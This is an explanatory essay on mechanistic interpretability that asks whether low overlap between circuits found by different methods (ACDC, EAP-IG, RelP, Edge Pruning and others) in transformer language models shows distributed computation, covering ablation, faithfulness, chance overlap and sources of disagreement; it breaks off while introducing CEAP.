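# Does disagreement between circuit-finding methods show that a neural network's computation is distributed?

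## Circuits, and how they are found

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. Much of their work is finding *circuits*, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections claimed to carry out a given behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers first found circuits by hand and now mostly use search algorithms, but different algorithms often return different circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two standard algorithms on the same tasks and models. On average, the two circuits for a task shared only 23% of the parts that appeared in either. One of the algorithms may be bad, or both may be fine and the network may contain no small circuit for the behaviour, because the behaviour depends slightly on nearly every part of it. The question is whether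 persistent disagreement is evidence for the second possibility.

### A transformer as a graph

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Each token position has a vector called the *residual stream*, which starts as a numerical encoding of the token. The layers update this vector one after another. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each of these components takes the current stream as input and adds its output back to the stream.

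Because components only ever add, the input to a late component is the sum of everything that earlier ones have put there. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component $i$ as

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j<i} y_j\Big),$$

where $y_0$ is the initial encoding and the sum runs over the components upstream of $i$. Every term in that sum is an *edge*, a connection through which one component's output reaches a later one. Edges can skip layers. A head in layer 2 has an edge to a head in layer 9, since its contribution is still in the stream when layer 9 comes to use it. The components and edges together form the network's computation graph, and a circuit is some part of that graph.

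GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the model. There are so many because each head has three separate inputs (a query and a key, which together determine the positions it copies from, and a value, which determines what it copies), and each input has its own edge from every earlier component. Any subset of the edges is a candidate circuit, which makes $2^{32491}$ candidates, so every search method has to use some shortcut instead of testing them all.

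### The running example

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), the task that most later studies use. The prompt is an unfinished sentence along the lines of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

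A short procedure solves the task: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced a similar procedure through GPT-2 small by hand, working back from the output, and found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers a last group, the name movers, away from "John" and towards "Mary", which they copy to the output. The other groups include heads that push against the right answer and backup heads that take over when the name movers fail. The researchers left the MLP blocks running, though they found that the model could not do the task when every MLP block after the first was switched off. The circuit therefore covers only the attention heads' part in the task, and the MLP blocks' part remains unexamined.

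Testing a circuit usually requires a second, *corrupted* prompt that resembles the original but doesn't call for the same answer. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Wang and colleagues put in three unrelated names. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, swap the two people, so that the right answer flips. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, they argue, the experiment isolates how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different problem from producing the right name at all.

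### Ablation, faithfulness and completeness

To learn whether a unit matters, researchers *ablate* it. They replace its activation (its output on the current prompt), run the rest of the network as usual, and see how the answer changes. The replacement can be zero, an average, or the unit's activation on another prompt.

Setting a unit's activation to zero is the most drastic way to ablate it. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the unit's typical output as a constant offset. They instead replaced activations with their averages over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. Averaging removes information that varies between sentences, such as which name appears, while keeping the fact that there is a name. Substitution inserts the unit's activation on the corrupted prompt, so each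 inserted activation is one the network actually produces. Many automated methods use substitution, which is also called activation patching or interchange ablation.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, think substitution is far too lenient and defend zero. They compared the signals that pass along each edge on original and corrupted IOI prompts and found an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. An entirely different sentence gave 0.597. I don't

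 think that figure settles much, because the two prompts differ only in the key names: nearly everything should match, and the small remainder is what the experiment sets out to isolate. It does show how much ordinary activity the rest of the network still supplies to a circuit under substitution.

Testing a whole circuit means ablating every edge outside it at once. Hanna and colleagues write the input to a component $v$ as

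$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\big],$$

where $i_e$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. With every $i_e$ at 1 this is the ordinary model on the ordinary prompt. With every $i_e$ at 0 it is the model on the corrupted prompt.

*Faithfulness* is how much of the full model's behaviour remains under this treatment. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the ratio

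$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a measure such as the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 3.5, the fully ablated one 0 and the circuit 2.8, faithfulness is 0.8. It can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out heads that push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues used the plain gap between model and circuit, which came to 0.46 out of 3.56, so their 26 heads retained 87% of the performance. Since a circuit can usually buy faithfulness with size, Mueller and colleagues score a method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network up to all of it.

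*Completeness* is how fully the behaviour disappears when the circuit itself is ablated. Marks and colleagues compute it as the faithfulness of the remainder, $f(M \setminus C)$, for which 0 is ideal. Wang and colleagues set a harder test. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the quantity

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small, where $F$ is the average logit difference. In words, the circuit and the full model should respond alike to the same damage. Their own circuit did well when they picked $K$ at random or removed one group of heads at a time. A search for damaging subsets then turned up a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference.

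Researchers mostly compare two circuits by their *overlap*, which is the number of edges or units they share divided by the number in at least one of them. Overlap ranges from 0 for disjoint circuits to 1 for identical ones.

### The search methods

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts circuit-finding algorithms into greedy search, linear estimation and learned masks. All of them take a model, a set of prompts and a measure of success, and return a subgraph, but they compute different quantities to find it.

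**Edge-by-edge removal.** ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, comes from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It begins with the complete graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it takes the incoming edges one at a time, substitutes the corrupted signal on that edge, and measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the intact model. The yardstick is KL divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. Let $G$ be the full model, $H$ the graph that remains so far, and $H'$ that graph without the edge under test. ACDC deletes the edge permanently if

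$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

with the threshold $\tau$ set by the researcher. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

ACDC scores the *additional* damage from losing an edge, given all the deletions before it, so an edge that looks dispensable early in the search might have looked essential if tested later. Conmy and colleagues test edges from later layers to earlier ones, and they report one case in which the order changed the result. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a sentence like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. ACDC must test every edge separately, which is impractical in a model such as CodeLlama-13B, where Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges.

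**Gradient estimates.** Edge attribution patching, or EAP, avoids those separate tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate what substitution *would* do from the slope of the measure at the original prompt. In the notation above, an edge from $u$ to $v$ gets the score

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \,\nabla_v L,$$

the change in the signal multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss $L$ to the input of $v$. Two forward runs of the model and one backward pass (the calculation that yields gradients in training) give the scores for all edges at once. EAP then keeps the $k$ edges with the largest scores, ignoring sign.

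Unlike ACDC, EAP scores each edge with all the others intact and estimates the effect of an ablation without performing it. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores accounted for only 27% of the variance in the true effects of substitution. EAP extrapolates in a straight line, so its estimate is wrong wherever the real curve bends. An edge at a flat spot scores nearly zero even if replacing its signal would ruin the answer. EAP also can't use KL divergence as its measure, because the divergence is at its minimum at the original prompt and every slope there is zero.

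Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), averages the slope over several blends of the two prompts:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\Big),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the numerical encodings of the original and corrupted prompts. Five steps were enough in their experiments. An edge with a flat slope at one end of the path will normally show a slope somewhere along it, and KL divergence becomes usable again. EAP and EAP-IG circuits both overlapped heavily with circuits from real ablations, yet the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful on many tasks, so high overlap with a reference circuit is no guarantee that a circuit works.

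Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' RelP (relevance patching) keeps the product but replaces the gradient with a factor from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes a network's output backwards and divides the credit among the units that contributed to it. RelP treats some nonlinear parts of the network, including the attention weights and the scaling factor in normalization, as constants during the backward pass, which removes much of the noise from the gradient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on 100 IOI prompts, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects of substitution, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. RelP therefore estimates the effect of ablating a single component far better, but it still misses whatever single ablations miss.

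**Learned masks.** Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, gives every edge an adjustable dial $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. The model's own weights stay frozen, and each component receives a blend of original and corrupted signals:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i} \big[\, z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \,\big]\Big),$$

where $\tilde{y}_j$ is the output of $j$ on the corrupted prompt and the sum includes the initial encoding. Gradient descent then tunes all the dials together to minimize the KL divergence between the full model and the masked one, with a penalty that pushes towards a target number of deleted edges. At the end the method rounds each dial to 0 or 1. No edge has a score of its own here in the way it does under EAP. The thing that Edge Pruning optimizes is the faithfulness of the whole set at a given size. On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, it matched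 the faithfulness of the next-best method's circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges.

DiscoGP, from Yu and colleagues, also learns masks, on individual weights as well as edges, and sets whatever it removes to zero. Its objective has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}.$$

The faithfulness term rewards a circuit for giving the full model's answer, and the sparsity term penalizes size. The completeness term, which Edge Pruning lacks, runs the rest of the network without the circuit and rewards predictions that are no better than an even guess among the possible answers. On IOI, DiscoGP found a circuit with about 2% of the edges and 2% of the weights that scored 100% by itself, while the remainder scored 49.2%. An ACDC circuit of similar size scored 51.6% under the same conditions, which is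 about chance. The comparison is a little unfair to ACDC, which chose its edges under substitution but was tested with zeros, the condition DiscoGP trains for. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate word, *sheaf*, for a circuit that can do the task with everything else set to zero.

### Sparse, redundant and distributed computation

Imagine a network with ten parts whose output is 1 when it does its task perfectly and 0 when it fails. In *sparse* computation, a small fraction of the parts produces the behaviour and the rest contribute little. For example, parts 1 and 2 might do the whole task together, with both necessary. In *redundant* computation, several groups of parts can each produce the behaviour on their own. Parts 1 and 2 might be able to do the task as a pair, and so might parts 3 and 4. In *distributed* computation, many parts each contribute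 a little, and no small subset reproduces what they do together. Each of the ten parts might add 0.1 to the output.

| Output of the network | Sparse | Redundant | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 ablated | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Parts 1 and 2 ablated | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Everything except parts 1 and 2 ablated | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

In the sparse network any reasonable method returns parts 1 and 2, but in the redundant network the methods give different results. A method that scores parts one at a time, as the EAP family does, gives every part a zero even if its estimates are perfect, because losing any single part makes no difference. ACDC returns a working pair, but which pair depends on where it starts. Going up from part 1, it deletes parts 1 and 2 because the other pair still works without them, and must then keep 3 and 4. Going down from part 10, it ends with 1 and 2. The two circuits have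 zero overlap, and both are perfectly faithful. Edge Pruning's objective scores the two pairs equally, so the starting values and the randomness of training determine which one it returns. DiscoGP's completeness term rules out both pairs, since the network would still succeed with either one removed. The smallest circuits that satisfy it have three parts, and there are four of them, including 1, 2 and 3.

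The methods disagree in a different way on the distributed network. Scoring its parts one at a time gives all ten the same score, so the choice of the top two is arbitrary. If ACDC measures damage as lost output, each deletion removes a tenth of the output, so ACDC keeps all ten parts when its threshold is below a tenth and deletes all ten when it is above. A learned mask limited to two parts reaches a faithfulness of 0.2 whichever two it keeps. Small circuits from this network can therefore have both low overlap and low faithfulness, whereas the redundant network gives circuits that overlap little but still work.

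Chen and colleagues (2025) describe these patterns as AND, OR and ADDER logic gates. The sparse network above is an AND, the redundant one an OR of two ANDs, and the distributed one an ADDER with ten inputs. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that corrupting a unit in a healthy run tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Chen and colleagues prove that corrupting recovers AND and ADDER gates in full but misses parts of OR gates, while restoring recovers OR and ADDER gates but misses parts of AND gates. Most search methods only use corruption. Testing one part at a time fails in both directions on the redundant network above, because corrupting part 1 has no effect while parts 3 and 4 remain, and restoring part 1 has no effect without part 2. Real networks can also mix the patterns. For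 example, two interchangeable pairs might produce most of the output, and the other parts the rest.

Finding a circuit requires choosing its *units*, which can be whole components, single neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights. This choice greatly changes the scale of the search. The models in Li and Subramani's study have between 234 and 1,188 components but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Heads and neurons are also generally *polysemantic*, as Marks and colleagues note, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than its activation space has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, so that a single feature involves many neurons and a single neuron many features. A computation that uses only two features could then run through hundreds of neurons, and so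 count as sparse if the units are features but distributed if they are neurons.

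## How much circuit-finding methods disagree

In symbols, the overlap of two circuits $A$ and $B$, also called the *Jaccard index* or intersection over union, is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Whether an overlap of 0.23 between two methods' circuits is low depends on the sizes of the circuits and on how much two random circuits of those sizes would overlap.

### Overlap expected by chance

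Suppose a network has $N$ edges and two circuits each hold a random fraction $p$ of them. An edge lands in both circuits with probability $p^2$, so they share about $p^2N$ edges. Together they cover $pN + pN - p^2N$ edges, because the shared ones count only once. The overlap expected by chance is therefore about

$$\frac{p^2N}{2pN-p^2N}=\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

In GPT-2 small, two random circuits with 1% of the edges have 325 edges each and share about three, an overlap of 0.005. The overlap expected by chance rises to 0.05 for circuits with 10% of the edges and to 0.33 for circuits with 50%. An overlap of 0.33 is therefore no better than chance for circuits with half the edges, but more than sixty times chance for circuits with 1%.

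When the circuits differ in size, holding fractions $p$ and $q$, the overlap expected by chance becomes $pq/(p+q-pq)$. Unequal sizes also limit how high the index can be. If a circuit of 100 edges lies entirely inside one of 400, the overlap is only 0.25.

The same arithmetic applies to circuits that researchers make different on purpose. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues penalized a second IOI search for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96 of them, an overlap of 0.041. That is about twice the overlap of random circuits of those sizes, which would share 46 edges and score 0.019, although the paper describes it as close to chance.

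### EAP-IG against RelP

Li and Subramani made the most direct comparison of two methods. They used five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were IOI, two-digit addition, true-or-false expressions, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit with both EAP-IG and RelP and took the top 10% as the circuit for that prompt. The circuit for the task consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits.

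On the same prompt, the component scores from EAP-IG and RelP had an average rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 when the units were components and 0.16 when they were neurons. Component circuits that the same method found for two different tasks overlapped more, by an average of 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP. At the component level, then, a circuit's contents depend more on the method that found it than on the task.

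The reason is largely the MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and only 26 MLP blocks, and a 10% circuit contains 24 components. MLP blocks made up 93.5% of the components EAP-IG selected in the base model and 98.5% in the instruction-tuned one. Any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 must share at least 18, so high overlap between tasks was unavoidable. The Gemma circuits for IOI and for true-or-false expressions were identical. RelP's IOI circuit in Gemma 2 2B was 81% attention heads, while EAP-IG's was 95% MLP blocks.

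Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks do general-purpose work that every task needs. A method that gives high scores to such blocks will return much the same circuit whatever the task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a method could achieve high overlap among its own circuits by always selecting the same one. High overlap therefore does not always show that a method has found the mechanism for a task.

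The 0.23 overlap also reflects little agreement at this level beyond the finding that MLP blocks matter. Both methods select MLP blocks far more often than their share of the network would predict. Given the circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report, two random sets of components would overlap by about 0.04. If each method kept its own numbers of heads and MLP blocks but otherwise chose at random, the average overlap over the thirty combinations of model and task would be about 0.19, which is close to the observed 0.23.

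For neurons, the same calculation from circuit sizes gives a chance overlap below 0.02 for every model and task. The observed overlap of 0.16 is more than eight times that, which makes it stronger evidence of a common signal than the 0.23 overlap for components, though most of the neurons still differ between methods.

The methods might disagree because one of them failed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that. It tested edge circuits in Llama 3.1 by measuring how closely circuits of many sizes match the full model, and RelP came first on three tasks and second on the other two. RelP's component circuits did worse than EAP-IG's in Li and Subramani's ablations, which compared the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. Removing the EAP-IG circuit lowered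 accuracy by an extra 56% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 11% for RelP. For neuron circuits, the figures were 49% for EAP-IG and 50% for RelP. The neuron result is harder to dismiss as one method's error, because the two methods found largely different sets of neurons that were about equally damaging to remove.

However, some of the disagreement may come from the direction in which Li and Subramani ran RelP. They ran it from the corrupted prompt, so it estimated the effect of *restoring* each unit, while EAP-IG averaged slopes along the path between the clean and corrupted prompts. Corrupting and restoring units detect different parts of a redundant circuit.

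### ACDC against gradient methods

EAP-IG and RelP are similar methods, so a comparison with ACDC, which performs real ablations, is a harder test of agreement. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) compared ACDC with two gradient methods on models that grade text, for example by rating a sentence's grammar from 1 to 5. The first, PEAP, is a version of EAP that scores an edge separately at each token position. The second, LRPEAP, is PEAP with RelP's rules in the backward pass.

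Across ten tasks, the top 200 edges from PEAP and LRPEAP overlapped by an average of 0.43 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.41 in Gemma-3-12B. The researchers also ran ACDC on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, in two answer formats. ACDC takes so much computation that they used only ten pairs of prompts. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with multiples of chance in brackets. Chance is defined strictly here, as the overlap that only one in a hundred random pairs of circuits exceeds.

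| Methods | Edge overlap | Component overlap |
|---|---|---|
| PEAP and LRPEAP | 0.31 (125×) | 0.55 (5.9×) |
| PEAP and ACDC | 0.03 (11×) | 0.16 (1.5×) |
| LRPEAP and ACDC | 0.03 (13×) | 0.14 (1.4×) |

The circuits that PEAP and ACDC find overlap much less in edges than in components, but the edge overlap is a larger multiple of what chance would produce. That multiple is evidence on whether the methods pick up a common signal, while the raw overlap is the share of their output that matches. An edge overlap of 0.03 is well above chance, but the two circuits still differ in almost all their edges. A researcher who wanted to study or remove "the" circuit would therefore get a different one depending on the method.

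Bayat Makou and colleagues found more agreement on a simpler task, in which models from the Pythia family copy a token from earlier in a sequence. ACDC's circuits overlapped with those from EAP and EAP-IG by 0.28 to 0.60. But in models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits the same size as ACDC's recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that ranking edges independently can produce a set that doesn't connect up. When a circuit fails at the task, its disagreement with other circuits is poor evidence about how the network does the task.

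### Why overlap and faithfulness come apart

Hanna and colleagues showed in 2024 that overlap is an unreliable guide to whether circuits do the same thing. They found circuits in GPT-2 small for several tasks and ran each circuit on the other tasks. Overall, overlap correlated with faithfulness, at 0.86 for components and 0.83 for edges. Most of that correlation came from the extremes, where nearly identical circuits could do each other's tasks and nearly disjoint ones could not.

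In the middle range, overlap predicted little about how faithful one task's circuit would be on another task. The capitals task was to complete "Tirana, the capital of" with a country, and the category task was to complete "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". The components of the two circuits overlapped by 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it.

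Overlap also counts every edge equally, even though a single edge can determine whether a circuit works. On a task of matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, a faithful circuit needed the edge from the input to the first MLP block. EAP scored this edge too low, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. Two circuits could therefore share all but one of their edges while only one of them works. Even overlap well above chance doesn't guarantee that circuits will work on each other's tasks. Circuits for unrelated tasks often overlapped by 5–15%, compared with the 1% expected for two random circuits that each contain 2% of the network's edges. Most of the circuits for unrelated tasks still had a faithfulness near zero on each other's tasks.

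Conversely, the two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues deliberately made different both solved every prompt. A comparison of methods therefore needs to report each circuit's faithfulness as well as their overlap.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Researchers use "disagreement" for at least four different comparisons, and each bears differently on whether the computation is distributed.

Two circuit-finding methods disagree when they return different circuits for the same model, task and prompts. Some disagreement is expected even if both methods work perfectly, because methods such as EAP and ACDC compute different quantities.

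Disagreement between *settings* arises within one method, when a researcher changes the threshold, the type of ablation or the measure of success. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved ACDC's threshold one step up or down, the size of the circuit changed by a factor of two to three. A threefold difference in size limits the overlap to 0.33, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Such a gap reflects the researcher's choice of threshold, and the two runs may still have ranked the edges the same way.

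Disagreement between *samples* comes from running the same method with the same settings on new prompts of the same kind. On the copying task, the circuits ACDC found in different runs overlapped by an average of 0.80 in the smallest Pythia model and 0.39 in the largest. Using more prompts should reduce the disagreement if the cause is noise, but not if individual prompts use different mechanisms.

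Different *random seeds* can produce different circuits even when the method, settings and prompts are fixed. This mainly affects learned masks, since EAP involves no randomness. If two seeds give different circuits that are equally small and faithful, the search has more than one good solution. Such a result is more direct evidence of interchangeable circuits than disagreement between methods, because both runs had the same objective.

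Comparisons between methods often include some of the other three. If a method's reruns overlap by only 0.4, a second method is unlikely to overlap with it by much more, so agreement between methods needs to be judged against each method's agreement with itself. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used 200 examples per circuit for direct ablation and 600 for gradient methods, and so cautions against comparing absolute values across methods. Each method still led to the same conclusion, that a circuit for IOI failed at completing sequences and a circuit for completing sequences failed at IOI. Methods can thus agree about what a circuit does without agreeing on every edge.

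### Five possible explanations

Low overlap between methods is real, but its size depends heavily on the units, the methods and the amount of data. At least five explanations could account for it:

- The measurement is unstable. The network may have one small circuit, which the methods recover imperfectly because of noise, approximations or different settings.
- The task name covers several mechanisms. Different prompts use different small circuits, and each method combines them differently.
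- The network has several interchangeable circuits. Each can do the task alone, and the methods differ in which one they return.
- The units are wrong. The computation would be small if researchers described it in learned features or pieces of the weights, but it runs through many components or neurons.
- The computation is distributed. Many units contribute a little, and every small circuit leaves out a substantial part of what the network does.

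Only the last of these implies that no small circuit exists.

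## The view that disagreement comes from the experiment

Circuit-finding methods could disagree even if a network carries out a behaviour with one small circuit. Each method estimates the importance of thousands of edges from a limited set of prompts, and its estimates may be too noisy to rank the edges. The network may also use different mechanisms for prompts that researchers group under one task, so any single circuit for that task would combine several. In both cases the disagreement would come from how researchers set up the experiment, and would be poor evidence that the computation is distributed.

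### Noisy scores

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit as a problem in statistics. On any one prompt $x$ with its corrupted partner $x'$, an edge $e$ has an effect $S(e,x,x')$, which is the change in the output measure when researchers replace that edge's signal with the corrupted one. The importance of the edge for the whole task is the average

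$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\big[S(e,x,x')\big]$$

over every prompt pair that could count as an example of the task. Nobody can run them all, so a method averages over a sample and then applies a rule, such as keeping the top $k$ edges. A different sample or a different rule can change the circuit while the model stays the same.

The researchers first measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts. They performed real ablations in GPT-2 small on IOI and greater-than, a task that involves completing a year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. The standard deviation of EAP's gradient estimates often exceeded their mean. Real ablations take too much compute to repeat in the larger models.

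Each real ablation gives the true effect of an edge for a given prompt, so the variation in the results comes from the edge mattering more for some prompts than for others, not from measurement error. EAP adds approximation error to that variation.

Averaging should reduce both. If an edge's scores have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the average over 100 prompts is typically off by 10%, and the average over 10,000 by 1%. But small errors matter when many edges lie near the cut-off. If two edges have true scores of 1.00 and 0.95 and independent errors of this size, the weaker edge gets the higher average in about 36% of runs with 100 prompts, but in fewer than one in 5,000 runs with 10,000 prompts.

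To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples, datasets drawn with replacement from the original prompts. Across three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B), the average overlap between circuits was 0.561. On IOI, it was 0.67 in GPT-2 small but 0.39 in the base Llama model.

But many of these circuits didn't reproduce the full model's answers. The base Llama model's IOI circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 11% for GPT-2 small. High overlap isn't always impressive, either. GPT-2 small had a perfect overlap of 1.00 on subject-verb agreement, where EAP-IG's circuit in a companion experiment consisted of a single edge.

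Circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped by 0.790, and those from paraphrased prompts by 0.799. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than individual edges are to sampling noise. This result is strange because a new dataset also introduces sampling noise. The base Llama model's error on IOI dropped from 66% to 15% with new datasets, so the experiments probably differed in something besides the choice of prompts. I would therefore treat 0.561 as the result of one set-up rather than a general noise level for EAP-IG.

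### Settings and ablations

Changing the settings had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven configurations of EAP and its variants with the most typical of the seven. On greater-than, one configuration's circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical one. The two configurations differed in how they combined scores across prompts (sum or median) and in what they replaced activations with (corrupted activations or averages). On IOI, the circuit from a variant that measures the slope only at the two end prompts had an overlap of 0.071.

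These circuits are tiny, and their sizes imply that the greater-than pair shares 3 edges out of 35 and the IOI pair 1 out of 14. The IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. In GPT-2 small, where the IOI circuits were wrong on only 10–14%, three of the seven configurations returned the same circuit and two more overlapped with it by 0.70 and 0.78. It is harder to attribute one exception to noise, in which a variant of EAP-IG found a five-edge circuit that shared one edge with the typical 20-edge circuit and had about the same error. Both circuits may be real solutions, or the test may be too easy if five edges can nearly pass it.

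The researchers also varied all the settings at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, producing 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges (1.4%) appeared in any of them, and four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. This fits a small circuit with an unclear boundary better than a computation spread evenly across most of the network. However, every configuration used a method from the EAP family, so they could all have missed the same edges.

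Some settings change the task that a circuit has to perform, rather than just adding noise. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the hand-found IOI circuit, whose original faithfulness score was 87%. They varied whether they ablated components or edges, what they replaced the activations with, and whether they intervened at every token or only at the positions the circuit specifies. The circuit scored above 100% under some combinations and below zero under others. The seven earlier circuit studies they reviewed had all used different procedures.

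The clearest example comes from tiny transformers that researchers compile from a program, so the true circuit is known. One of these models computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". Its attention head needs the position of each character, which one edge supplies. The positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's signal with the signal from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge looks unnecessary. Setting the signal to zero removes the position information, so the edge looks essential.

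Conmy and colleagues tested three methods (ACDC, a learned mask and a gradient estimate) on these models using substitution, but compared the results with the circuit needed under zero ablation. None of the methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues applied all three methods to edges and used the circuit needed under substitution as the reference, each method recovered it perfectly. Very different algorithms can therefore agree when they are used to find the same kind of component under the same ablation. But these models are far simpler than any trained language model, and they contain no noise or competing mechanisms.

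Miller and colleagues also worried that the IOI circuit's faithfulness varied widely between prompts, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher, in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced such extremes to dividing by the full model's effect, which can be close to zero. If the full model shifts the probability by 0.01 and the circuit shifts it by 0.21, faithfulness is 2,100%, although the two shifts differ by only 0.2. An extreme score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the circuit has missed something.

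### Steadier methods

If the estimator is at fault, a better one should make circuits more stable. Wu and colleagues built one called CEAP (conductance-based EAP) by correcting a flaw in EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in $K$ small steps. Let $a_k$ be the signal on an edge at step $k$, and $g_k$ the slope of the output measure with respect to that signal. The two scores are

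$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a_K-a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k).$$

EAP-IG gives the slope at each step the same weight, even if the signal barely moves during that step. CEAP instead multiplies each slope by how much the signal moves during its step.

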